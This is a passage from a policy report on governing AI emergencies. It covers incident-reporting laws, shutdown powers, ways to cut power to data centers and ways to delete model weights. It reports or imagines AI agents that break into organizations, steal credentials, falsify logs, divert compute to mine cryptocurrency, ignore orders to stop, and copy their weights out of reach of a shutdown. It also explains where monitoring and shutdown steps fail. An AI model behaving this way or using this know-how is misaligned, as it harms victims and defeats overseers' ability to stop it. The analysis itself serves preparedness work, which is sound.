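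This counts against the argument for a narrow law, at least in its present form. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written with a team led by Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, explains that SB 53 is meant to produce evidence. Acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting too long leaves people exposed, so the law has companies supply the facts for later rules. The attack was among the most informative AI incidents so far, but the law did not require anyone to report it. The public learned of it because the two companies chose to publish what they knew.

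California Governor Newsom responded on September 18 with *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). He asked the state's Government Operations Agency whether it was feasible to require a "kill switch" for leading models, with independent organizations regularly verifying that it works. He also asked whether to add a range of loss-of-control incidents, including the recent ones, to those that companies must report.

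The agency's November 18 recommendations would require companies to develop verified procedures for shutting down their models and would let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation from January.

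Pairing the power with a tested procedure makes sense, because a company that has never practiced a shutdown may not be able to carry one out when ordered. But under the September order, the agency has until May 1, 2027 to publish the criteria for becoming an independent verification organization, so even if the legislature acted immediately, nobody could start certifying kill switches much before then.

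Other states are following California's first law rather than its new proposals. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. Like California's law, it requires safety frameworks, and it gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists similar bills in Illinois, Michigan and Massachusetts, and notes that the federal government has actively opposed such state rules. This opposition included an executive order in December 2025. But Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) judge in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that only an act of Congress could generally override the state laws.

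### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Union is the clearest example of a government that already has legal power over general-purpose models. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that ignore such a request. The fine can be up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the company can challenge it in the EU's courts.

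The Act also requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The details are in a Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies do not have to sign it, but those that don't must show another way that they comply with the Act. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Code gives companies two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Reporting an incident does not count as admitting fault.

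An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, the National Law Review reported that month. The reporting duties for general-purpose models fall under separate rules, so they still apply.

The Commission's power works best for a model that is on sale, because a recall takes the product away from customers. In an emergency, the main danger may come from a model that has no customers. One of the models that attacked Hugging Face was an unreleased research model. The Commission probably could not recall a model that its developer had never put on the European market. An investigation and a formal request would probably also take longer than the attack did.

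The UK has no comparable AI law, but ministers can make temporary emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. They must be satisfied that an event threatens serious damage, for instance to human welfare or national security, that the need is urgent, and that existing law might not be enough. The regulations lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after 30 days in any case. UK law is better than American law at specifying who decides, what evidence they need and how their decisions are reviewed. But the power is untested, and ministers did not use it even for COVID-19, when Parliament passed a separate law.

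Mengesha and colleagues suggest testing these arrangements against a scenario in which an unreleased model copies itself to rented cloud servers. They ask who would detect it, which agency would be responsible, whom that agency should consult and what legal powers it would need. A British minister might be able to order a cloud company to switch off servers in London, but would have little power over servers in Virginia. A copy that has just arrived has not damaged anything, so the minister might also struggle to show that it threatens serious damage until it does something worse.

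The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has also found that the government lacks powers it would need in an AI emergency. The government does check for a separate problem, shortages of people or equipment. According to Mengesha and colleagues, its National Capabilities Assessment covered all 23 national response capabilities in 2026 and, for the first time, used a red team to look for faults in the results. But the UK still lists AI as a chronic risk rather than a sudden one, so planners have no official scenario in which the adversary is an AI system. They could find that a capability works well in a flood without learning much about whether it would work against a rogue AI.

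### China

Chinese leaders have been unusually explicit about AI emergencies. In April 2025, President Xi Jinping called for systems of technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. Two months earlier, the government had listed AI security in its National Emergency Response Plan as a danger to monitor, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases.

The legal basis is the Emergency Response Law. Zhang and colleagues explain that it divides the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for warning signs, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. Governments from the county level upward lead the response, and the State Council, China's cabinet, takes charge of the most serious emergencies. In many kinds of emergency, officials can restrict the use of equipment, close premises, presumably including data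 centers, and suspend business activities that might make the harm worse. Such orders face few outside checks, so an official could act quickly on weak evidence, and a mistaken shutdown might take longer to correct.

China has extended the four phases to AI through guidance rather than law. In September 2025 TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guidelines sort incidents into four levels of severity and ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and hidden "backdoors" in models. Under the guidelines, companies should monitor inputs and outputs automatically, contain incidents quickly, and review their own response afterward.

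The guidelines give China a written procedure that connects a company's engineers to an existing national system. Most countries have no such procedure. But Zhang and colleagues find that Chinese rules mostly target harmful content and ordinary security failures rather than catastrophes. The guidelines also concern services, and many of the binding rules apply only to services open to the public. This leaves much the same gap as in Europe, because a model that escaped during training would not yet be part of any service.

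### Agreements between governments

If an AI system were running on servers in six countries, each government might have adequate powers and still fail to stop it, because the system could keep running in whichever country acted last. Chatham House, a British policy institute, therefore wants governments to draft agreements before a crisis. *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* makes a similar case and suggests that governments already have the legal tools but have not agreed how and when to use them together.

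*The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency* takes as its models the WHO's power to declare a health emergency, the treaties on nuclear accidents, and the 24-hour contact points that police forces use for cybercrime. It argues that agreed triggers, named coordinators and fast channels save time in each case.

The Chernobyl accident supports drafting agreements before an emergency. In April 1986, workers at a Swedish power station detected radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet Union had announced the accident. Governments agreed on a treaty requiring early notification only that September. The comparison with AI is weak in one respect, because Sweden could discover the accident by measuring the air, while a country might not be able to tell that suspicious traffic on its networks came from another country's runaway model.

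A first channel of this kind may now exist. In September 2026, Axios reported that the United States had announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for AI incidents. The channel would be most useful if an American model attacked Chinese networks on its own. Chinese officials might reasonably take this for an attack by the US government, and a prompt warning could prevent retaliation. US officials could also tell Chinese engineers what to look for.

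To give such a warning, one government would have to admit to a rival that an American or Chinese company had lost control of a valuable system. The rival would have to answer the call and believe the warning. In February 2023, China's defense ministry declined a call from the US defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Channels work better when officials use them regularly for small matters, so the dialogue may be as important as the emergency line.

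Most countries would have little to contribute to such a system yet. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) assessed 24 countries using information public by the end of August 2026. Most had suitable institutions, but at most seven (fewer than 30%) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Emergency response and cross-border exercises were also among the clearest gaps. Countries may have secret plans that the survey missed, but these would be of little use to foreign officials who need to know whom to contact.

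### What companies have promised

For now, the developer is usually the only organization that can stop a model within minutes. Many developers have published safety policies built on if-then commitments. For example, a company might promise that if a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, the company will protect the weights against well-equipped thieves before releasing the model. A usable commitment specifies the ability, the test that would reveal it, the person responsible and the measure that follows, which can be as drastic as deleting the weights.

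This avoids having to predict when a danger will arrive. Such a trigger has worked at least once, even though the test results were unclear. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter protections to its model Claude Opus 4 because the company could no longer rule out that the model had crossed a threshold for help with weapons.

The EU's Code of Practice builds on the same idea. Developers define risk levels, including at least one that no current model has reached, and estimate when their models will reach it. In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have proposed a voluntary framework with "yellow lines" that call for more protection and "red lines" that can stop further development or release. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed more general safety commitments in December 2024.

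The developer usually writes the commitment, runs the test and decides whether the model has passed. Mengesha and colleagues point out that thresholds differ substantially between companies and that outsiders cannot reliably confirm whether a model has crossed one. They also think competition tends to defeat voluntary restraint.

Anthropic's policy is the best-known example of that pressure. In the first version, from 2023, the company promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In version 3.0, from February 2026, it no longer promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and adds regular public reports on risk. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace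 of AI development.

That argument may be right about a long pause in development, but it is much weaker for an emergency. A company that stops one misbehaving model for a week loses some revenue and research time, but does not let its rivals dominate the field. It could give up the general promise to pause and still commit firmly to stopping a particular system within an hour of a stated alarm. The 30-minute rule that OpenAI adopted after the July attack is close to such a commitment.

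SB 53 makes some of these promises enforceable, because large developers must follow the frameworks they publish, and the attorney general can seek penalties if they don't. But a company can weaken its framework, and then has to follow only the weaker version, as long as it publishes that version and its reasons within 30 days.

Most of these policies also focus more on preventing an emergency than on handling one. Zhang and colleagues find that they match the first two of China's four phases, prevention and monitoring, and compare them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A government would learn little from them about what a company would do after its model had copied itself elsewhere.

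### Can anyone act on a report?

Reporting rules seem to be based on the assumption that whoever receives a report can act on it. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, say that California's 24-hour deadline lets the state mount a rapid emergency response. To check this against the July attack, the table shows when a report would have been due if each deadline had applied, counting from June 27, when OpenAI's on-call staff traced the agents' activity to a test, and from July 20, when OpenAI found Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files.

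| Deadline | Due if counted from June 27 | Due if counted from July 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (California, imminent danger) | June 28 | July 21 |
| 72 hours (New York) | June 30 | July 23 |
| 5 days (EU Code, serious cybersecurity breach) | July 2 | July 25 |
| 15 days (California, other incidents) | July 12 | August 4 |

The attack began on July 11. Three of the four reports would have come in time to prevent it if the deadlines had run from June 27, but none would have if they had run from July 20, however short the deadline. The definition of an incident therefore matters more here than whether companies have one day or five to report it. Nobody outside OpenAI had suffered any harm by June 27, so a rule that requires reports only after harm would not have applied yet. The FRONTIER Act would cover near misses, but Bureau of AI says the Act would also attach civil penalties to them.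 If Congress punishes near misses themselves, rather than failures to report them, companies will have a reason not to look for them too closely.

If a report had reached California's Office of Emergency Services on June 28, the office could not have ordered OpenAI to stop the tests. It also might not have understood the report. When the law passed, McKay asked in *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* whether the office would know what to do with a report about a deceptive AI system. The text of the law published by Counsel Stack would have allowed the office to send the report to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security, but none of them had a clear power to stop the tests either.

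So the assumption fails for an emergency in California, but an office that receives reports can be useful without the power to order a shutdown. If an office with a few technically trained staff had received reports from both Hugging Face and OpenAI, it might have connected the attack to OpenAI's agents days before the companies did. It could also have warned other companies at risk of attack.

California's law does not include potential victims among those to whom the office may send reports, and it exempts the reports from the state's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. There are good reasons for this secrecy, since a detailed report might help an attacker, but the state could still let the office send potential victims a short warning that left out the company's name and the method of attack.

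Reports can also help lawmakers write better rules, even when nobody can act on them immediately. That was the main purpose of SB 53, and a 15-day deadline is adequate for it. Starting January 1, 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed, according to its *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. If the first report lists very few incidents, legislators will have to work out whether little went wrong in 2026 or whether the law did not count what went wrong, as in July.

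## Could the computers running a dangerous system be shut down in time?

An official with clear authority to stop an AI system still needs a practical way to do it. The most obvious way is to switch off the system's computers, because no AI system can run without computers.

The largest of these computers are hard to hide. Many new AI data centers need 100 to 1,000 megawatts (MW) of power, about as much as a medium-sized city, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Measuring and Standardizing AI's Energy and Environmental Footprint*. A site that size needs power lines, cooling equipment and thousands of scarce chips, so it leaves a trail of permits, deliveries and electricity bills. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) cites a projection that American AI data centers will grow from 5,000 MW in 2025 to 50,000 MW by 2030.

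*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats compute as the main point at which governments could intervene. The three researchers work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a global halt to the most advanced AI development. They note that only dozens of highly advanced factories make the chips, so a government could start counting the chips where they are made.

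### Running a model is easier to hide than training one

Those facts help most with finding where somebody is training a large model, but in an emergency, responders need to find where a finished model is running. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible, as Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a report from Brown University.

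Suppose one copy of a model needs a single rack of servers that draws 120 kilowatts. Ignoring cooling, a 100 MW data center has enough power for about 800 of these racks, so no one could tell from its electricity bill which rack is running a rogue AI. Much smaller sites could also run the model. Bauer (2025), in *Data Center Event*, counted about 60 data center connections that dropped off the grid during a single power fault in July 2024, with losses of 2 to 85 MW each. Even 2 MW would power 16 racks.

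The copy might also run on hardware that its owner thinks is being used for something else. Fortune (2026) reported in March that a Chinese AI agent had secretly diverted computing power to mine cryptocurrency. Such an agent might also divert computing power to run another copy of itself.

### Six steps from monitoring to the power grid

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so unplugging one machine would not shut them down, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Companies are therefore trying out layers of defenses. Colgan and colleagues order the options from least to most drastic.

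| Step | Who acts | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Monitor the system | Developer, or the firm using the model | The system hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Cut its network access and cancel its credentials | Developer or cloud provider | The system has accounts that nobody knows about |
| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are running on machines the developer does not control |
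| 4. Shut down the building | Data center operator | The operator refuses, does not answer or has lost control of its own systems, and a court order takes time |
| 5. Force network companies to disconnect the building | Internet carriers, internet exchanges, building operator | Officials overlook one connection, or lack a suitable and tested legal power |
| 6. Disconnect the building from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the servers on, or the system uses computers abroad |

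The July break-in at Hugging Face reached only the third step. OpenAI could stop its agents because they were running on its own machines, and even then it needed ten days to find every running version.

The ladder of shutdown options does not include asking the system to stop, which may not work. Fortune reports that an agent belonging to Summer Yue, who works on the safety of AI agents at Meta, started mass-deleting her email and carried on although she told it several times to stop. She was able to cut it off because she knew where it was running.

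The first three steps require some control over the software or its accounts. The last three require knowing where the computers are, and they affect everyone else who uses the building. Disconnecting a site from the grid is the least precise and most expensive step, so it matters only if the earlier ones have failed. Colgan and colleagues see four ways that could happen: the developer is unwilling to act, the developer is unable to act, the system has used its own credentials and monitoring against the people in charge, or people can't agree quickly enough that control has been lost.

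A capable AI system could cause all four failures, for example by persuading a manager to wait and feeding false data to the engineers. Colgan and colleagues therefore expect the failures to occur together in exactly the cases where a shutdown is most needed. If the failures were independent and each had a one in ten chance, all four would occur in only one in 10,000 cases.

### An agent on leased servers

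In the main scenario, a mid-sized firm licenses a leading model and retrains it for commercial cyber operations. The firm runs the agent on leased servers in a colocation data center, a building whose operator rents space and power to many customers. The license limits what the firm may build and sell but gives the original developer no control over the agent or the servers. The developer therefore cannot shut the agent down, and step 3 fails.

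Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It creates new credentials under the firm's verified billing account. Step 2 fails because nobody has a full list of what the agent can reach. The agent extracts payments disguised as consulting fees and adapts faster than the defenders. The firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong because the agent is supplying false logs.

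Colgan and colleagues deliberately chose a moderately dangerous system, because officials might ignore the legal obstacles in an emergency that threatened civilization. In their scenario, the case for a shutdown is strong, but a utility's lawyers would probably still want an order before the utility cut the power.

The scenario also shows a weakness in a popular safeguard, having cloud companies verify who their customers are. Barnett and colleagues suggest this to make it harder for a rogue AI to rent servers. It would stop an agent with a false name and a stolen card, but not the agent in this scenario, which uses a real customer's account.

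### Why cutting the power might not work

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways a shutdown order could fail, including difficulty locating the agent, backup power at the site, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

Barnett and colleagues suggest that investigators might find the agent by tracing its internet address to a building. But an agent can relay its traffic through other people's machines, so the first address may belong to a victim. Barnett and colleagues think tracking the agent down could be effectively impossible if it is running on many household computers.

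Backup power is a more certain problem, because data centers have already shown that they can run without the grid. On July 10, 2024, a part failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia. POWER Magazine describes six brief faults within 82 seconds, none lasting longer than 66 milliseconds. They were enough to make data centers disconnect themselves and switch to backup power. About 1,500 MW of demand vanished from the grid at once, according to NERC's *Incident Review Large Load Loss*. (NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, oversees the reliability of the grid.)

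A larger event followed at 7:56 a.m. on July 22, 2026, when another line in northern Virginia failed and data centers drawing 2,970 MW began moving to backup power. The grid's voltage jumped because so much demand had disappeared, and PJM, the regional grid operator, reports that this drove a second group of data centers off the grid. About 3,800 MW moved to backup power in total, which Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, calls the largest transfer PJM has experienced. The American Public Power Association says it happened without warning.

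A government could cut a data center's grid connection, but data centers have backup equipment for power cuts. Batteries typically power the servers until diesel generators start, and many sites store enough fuel for a day or more. Some AI companies are also turning to on-site gas generation, and cutting the grid connection would not affect a site that generates its own electricity. To stop the servers, somebody has to go in and switch off the backup supply. This usually requires the operator's help, and a government that had that help would not need to involve the utility.

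The Virginia events also suggest that disconnecting many data centers at once could harm the grid. Henry warns in *Large Load Risk* that sudden drops in demand can threaten its stability. In November 2026, NERC and PJM sent federal regulators separate proposals for reliability rules on large computing sites (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). The proposals are motivated by concern about accidental disconnection, but regulators already writing rules for these sites could also ask operators to show how they would power down deliberately and in what order.

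### The missing legal route

American electricity law offers essentially no fast way to disconnect a data center, according to Colgan and colleagues. Heatmap News' *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue AI* (2026) explains that the people who wrote the rules did not anticipate an urgent need to cut off an industrial site, let alone one whose computers could harm people thousands of miles away. Officials could eventually get a court order, but the AI system might have copied itself elsewhere by then. Colgan and colleagues still think the courts are the realistic option if companies do not act voluntarily, and they consider disconnection from the grid a weak fallback at best.

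The US government can ask data centers to leave the grid at short notice, but that does not shut down their computers. In July 2026, the Energy Department told East Coast data centers to run on backup generators during a heatwave so that households could use more grid power for air conditioning (Hale, 2026, *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*). The servers were meant to keep running, and the measure relied on operators who had no reason to resist.

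### What would make a shutdown faster

The easiest improvement is probably a standing agreement between governments and cloud companies. It could specify the contacts on each side, how they prove their identity, what evidence is enough to isolate a customer, and who pays for a false alarm. Cloud companies can already cut off customers who do not pay, so they have most of the tools and procedures they would need.

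*Beyond Training* (2026) sets out four stages for this kind of control: slowing a customer's access, suspending the customer, retiring a version of the model, and closing the whole platform. Four large providers have parts of it. Anthropic has published a procedure for slowing access, then suspending it, then terminating it. OpenAI and Amazon publish procedures for retiring a product, but these are designed to give customers advance notice, which helps in ordinary business but makes the procedures useless when a model has to be stopped immediately.

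In July 2025, Barnett and colleagues rated the technical readiness of many other measures. A "high" rating means that no technological hurdle remains, and a "low" rating means that no working prototype exists.

| Measure | How it could help in an emergency | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking chip shipments | Shows who received the chips | High |
| Inspecting data centers | Confirms that the chips are still there | High |
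| Concentrating AI chips in registered data centers | Leaves fewer places to search | Medium |
| Controls at the data center, such as chip kill switches | Lets people on site stop the chips | High |
| Location checks built into chips | Show roughly where a chip is now | Low |
| Usage limits built into chips | Could let an authority restrict chips from a distance | Low |
| Monitoring consumer computers | Might find copies outside data centers | Low |

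A measure rated "high" may not have been put in place yet. A government could use existing technology to compile a register of data centers, but it would have to require companies to report their chips, send inspectors and keep the register up to date. Barnett and colleagues want international tracking of chips to begin soon, because it becomes harder as more go into use.

Location checks are of limited use in an emergency shutdown. In one design, a trusted server sends a chip a coded question and times the answer. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If the answer comes back in 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometers of the server. This could reveal that someone had smuggled a chip to another continent, but it would not identify the building, so responders would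 still need the register.

### Building an off switch in advance

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) proposes a much larger system called an Off Switch. It would include the technology, laws and institutions that a legitimate authority would need to halt dangerous AI development and use worldwide, possibly for decades. It would have several levels, so governments could stop one kind of activity without stopping everything. Rapid response to a rogue AI would be only one part of it.

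They think that advanced AI will probably cause human extinction unless governments halt its development, but they do not expect everybody to agree. They argue that people who disagree about the danger could still agree that governments should be able to stop AI development if they later decide to. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) adds that building the necessary infrastructure could take years, so waiting for agreement might mean starting too late. A later paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, proposes a treaty that would stop dangerous advances while preserving access to current, safe AI applications.

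The argument for preserving an option is persuasive for cheap, limited measures such as the register. It is weaker for a worldwide monitoring system, because whoever ran the system might misuse it. Barnett and Scher accept that the switch carries some risk of abuse for authoritarian ends, which they hope to reduce by sharing control between countries.

Judging by their list of open questions, no one is close to a finished design. They ask what the simplest workable version would be, how to balance false alarms against missed threats, and whether an American president could legally halt AI development tomorrow. They also ask whether each data center has several independent means of shutdown, in case one fails. An operator could answer that last question this month, without a treaty.

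### Proposals in the United States and the UK

*Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* (McEachran, 2026) lists three 2026 bills before Congress that deal with shutdowns. Representative Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, from July, would force developers to slow, suspend or shut down systems that could cause catastrophic damage. The Stop Rogue AI Act, from September 15, would have NIST write standards for controlling AI agents. Representative Tom Kean Jr. introduced the AI Emergency Button Act on September 24.

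Colgan and colleagues criticize current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how anyone would carry out the decision. This seems slightly unfair, since the AI Kill Switch Act and California's plan for verified shutdown procedures both concern what developers must be able to do. But those measures apply mainly to step 3. In the leased-server scenario, an order to the developer achieves nothing, and the officials would need help from a building operator who may not know about the law.

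In the UK, ministers would still have to rely on temporary emergency regulations, which nobody has tested on a data center. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025, extends security regulation to larger data centers. That could give officials the start of a register of these sites, though the bill is aimed at hackers rather than rogue AI. NEPIC, a British industry body, tells companies that disconnecting users or closing a data center would stop nearly all of today's AI services, because third parties host them. It considers software on local devices harder to stop, because that requires remote access to the device and an off switch that the user hasn't disabled.

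Many British organizations also use American models. If the US government ordered an American developer to shut one down, a hospital in Leeds could lose software that depends on it, without any British minister having made a decision.

Elsewhere, the rules are mostly vague. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a survey of provisions for halting AI, found that South Korea's AI law may only imply that companies need a way to shut systems down. It found nothing binding in the safety commitments that leading developers made in Seoul in 2024.

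### A kill switch is also a target

Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, opposes kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a switch built into every chip would be a permanent weakness that hackers and hostile states could exploit. He rejected the comparison with software that lets people erase a lost phone, because the phone's owner chooses whether to use it.

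The risk of misuse is a serious objection to remote switches in chips. If one stolen key could disable most of the world's AI chips, many governments and criminals would try to steal it. A rogue AI might also want it. Barnett and Scher list among their unsolved problems how to stop a misaligned AI from using the switch to shut off other AI systems, perhaps including those that defenders rely on.

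Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers fail safe, so that tampering with one disconnects the system. That is sensible if the greater danger is a rogue AI disabling the breaker, but it also lets an attacker black out a data center just by tampering with the breaker. The breaker should fail safe at a site that trains experimental models, where an unnecessary shutdown is a nuisance, but the choice is much less obvious at a site that supports an emergency room.

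The objection is weaker against slower, more local methods. A remote hacker can do little with a switch that two people have to turn inside the building. A standing agreement adds no new technical weakness, because the cloud company could already disconnect its customers. It does create a risk of forged orders, so the company should call back on a known number before acting. Each check takes minutes, and that delay is usually worth accepting for a large shutdown but not for isolating a single customer.

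### Hospitals, banks and firms depend on the same servers

According to *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), American critical infrastructure is coming to depend on AI for its core functions faster than operators can protect against the risks. An emergency shutdown order could therefore stop a hospital from reading scans, or a bank from checking payments for fraud. Gruetzemacher expects the most extreme shutdowns, which would include power and production, to disrupt medicine, food and water for billions of people. He would reserve them for cases where people are about to lose control of their future altogether.

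Staged shutdown is a partial answer. An operator might first block a suspicious customer's outgoing connections, then switch off that customer's servers, and close the building only if both fail. Most other customers would not notice the first two stages. But the first stage warns an adversarial system that more is coming, so the operator should begin by limiting what the system can do next, usually by blocking its network access. Slowing the system down first would warn it and leave it time to respond.

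Fallback plans are the other answer. McEachran advises organizations to plan for an AI shutdown, and Gruetzemacher argues that leaders will be readier to order one if they know the country can cope. The trade-off that applies to automatic triggers supports his argument. Suppose a shutdown would prevent $10 billion of harm if the alarm is real and cost $1 billion if it is false. Officials should act if they think the alarm has at least a 9% chance of being real. If fallback plans cut the cost of a false alarm to $200 million, that threshold falls to about 2%, so officials can act on weaker evidence and therefore earlier.

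A fallback has to be separate from the system it replaces. If a hospital's second supplier uses the same model as the first, or rents servers in the same building, one shutdown order will stop both. Many organizations probably do not know whether their fallback is separate, because their suppliers have suppliers of their own.

### From alarm to shutdown

The table follows a case like the leased-server scenario from the first alarm to a confirmed shutdown. It assumes that a hospital raises the alarm, the agent is running in only one data center, which is in the United States, and the operator obeys a valid order. The times are guesses, except for the 30 minutes, which comes from OpenAI's new limit for disproving its most severe alerts.

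| Step | Without preparation | With preparation | What the preparation consists of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that the alarm is real | 4 hours | 30 minutes | A rule that staff must act unless they can disprove it |
| Find the building and the servers | 24 hours | 2 hours | A register and named contacts |
| Obtain a valid order | 48 hours | 1 hour | A standing agreement |
| Reach the operator and cut the network | 6 hours | 15 minutes | Staff on duty who know the procedure |
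| Switch off the servers and their backup power | 2 hours | 15 minutes | A tested shutdown plan |
| Confirm that nothing is still running | 12 hours | 2 hours | Records that the agent cannot alter |
| **Total** | **96 hours** | **6 hours** | |

Without preparation, the shutdown takes four days, half of which is spent getting the order. If Congress created a fast legal power to issue the order and changed nothing else, getting it might take an hour, but the shutdown would still take 49 hours. This supports Colgan and colleagues' complaint that deciding who gives the order is not enough.

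Six hours is optimistic. In July, OpenAI took about five and a half hours after the final alert just to begin stopping its tests, and it did not have to find a building or persuade another company. If the operator refused to cooperate and the utility cut the power instead, generators with two days of fuel would keep the computers running, and the shutdown would take 54 hours instead of 6.

Whether six hours is fast enough depends on the agent. The agents in the July break-in took almost 13 hours to gain administrator-level access at Hugging Face, so a six-hour response might have interrupted them. But an agent that only needs to copy its weights elsewhere could send a terabyte in a little over two hours at one gigabit per second. In the prepared case, the operator cuts the network after 3 hours and 45 minutes. Letting the operator do so before the order arrives would save an hour, but the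 copying would still finish first. Limiting the servers' upload speed could gain more time than a new law, since copying a terabyte at 100 megabits per second would take 22 hours.

### What a shutdown assumes about the system

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) names three conditions for an off switch to work: people must identify the dangerous activity in time, it must be confined to equipment they can reach, and stopping it must not create a greater hazard. People can cut the power without understanding the model, but whether these conditions hold depends on what the model can do. A system that falsifies its logs delays detection, and one that earns money can rent servers in another country. If hospitals find a system useful enough, officials will hesitate to shut it down.

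The second condition may fail abruptly. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident is unlikely to involve just two or three data centers, because a system that has spread beyond one has probably spread much further. Slightly expanding a plan that works for one data center may therefore not be enough once the system has spread.

Switching off the system also does not undo what it has already done. In the leased-server scenario, anyone who had obtained the stolen credentials could still use them. Colgan and colleagues limit their analysis to agents that cannot quickly re-establish themselves elsewhere. They write that shutting an agent down is unlikely to work if it can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

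## Would deleting a model's weights end the threat?

Shutting down the servers leaves the model's weights on disk, and anyone who can read the disk can start the model again. Deleting every copy of the weights would be a capability-agnostic response, because nobody can run a model without its weights, however capable it was. But a large developer has many copies, and responders would have to delete them all.

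### Finding and erasing the copies

During training, engineers regularly save checkpoints, snapshots of the weights from which they can resume after a crash. Once the model is in use, each group of servers that answers users holds a full set of weights in memory. There are also backups and versions that researchers have trained further for particular jobs. Cloud companies that sell access to the model may have copies in their data centers.

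Missing even one copy of the weights can leave the threat in place. A checkpoint from late in training is nearly as capable as the finished model, and somebody could complete the training for a small part of the original cost. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) applied the company's stricter security rules to any model that was dangerous at any stage of training. It also required contracts holding distribution partners to similar safety measures. Without such a contract, a developer might delete its own copies while a partner kept selling the model.

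To delete a model's weights, engineers can overwrite or physically destroy the drives that hold them. If they have only ever stored the weights in encrypted form, they can instead destroy the encryption key, which may be just 32 bytes long. This makes every copy locked with that key unreadable at once, including forgotten backups. But a server normally has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so engineers must also switch off the running servers. Any copy that somebody saved without encryption also stays readable, and anyone with a spare key can still decrypt the other copies.

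### Why nobody can prove that no copy remains

An inspector can check that a drive is blank, but not that no other drive holds a copy of the weights. If a developer has 100 copies and its staff have a 99% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that they find all 100 is 0.99^100, or about 37%. In July 2026, OpenAI at first missed a running version of its models, even though running copies are easier to find than stored ones because they use chips and power.

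Smallpox is a useful comparison. After eradicating the disease, governments agreed to keep the remaining virus in just two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. In 2014, staff clearing out a storage room near Washington found forgotten vials of it dating from the 1950s.

A developer can get better evidence by restricting copies from the start. A page by Anthropic (2026) includes security plans from 2024 under which no employee would have standing high-level access to the weights. Anyone who needed access would get it temporarily, after a colleague approved it, and the company would plant fake weights to catch intruders. With complete records of access, investigators could check each time somebody handled the real weights. If nobody had altered them, the records would be good evidence, but not proof.

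Governments have previously ordered companies to delete models for other reasons. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission made the photo app company Everalbum delete facial recognition models developed using its customers' pictures and confirm the deletion in writing. Written confirmation may be enough when a company has little to gain from keeping the model, but it is weaker evidence when the model cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

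### Thirteen minutes to copy a model

The size of a model depends mainly on its number of parameters, which are mostly its weights. The minimum time to copy it is

time in seconds = parameters × bytes per parameter × 8 ÷ line speed in bits per second.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Sending it over a line that carries 10 gigabits per second would take 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes.

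| Line speed | 27 billion parameters | 1 trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megabits per second | 36 minutes | 22 hours |
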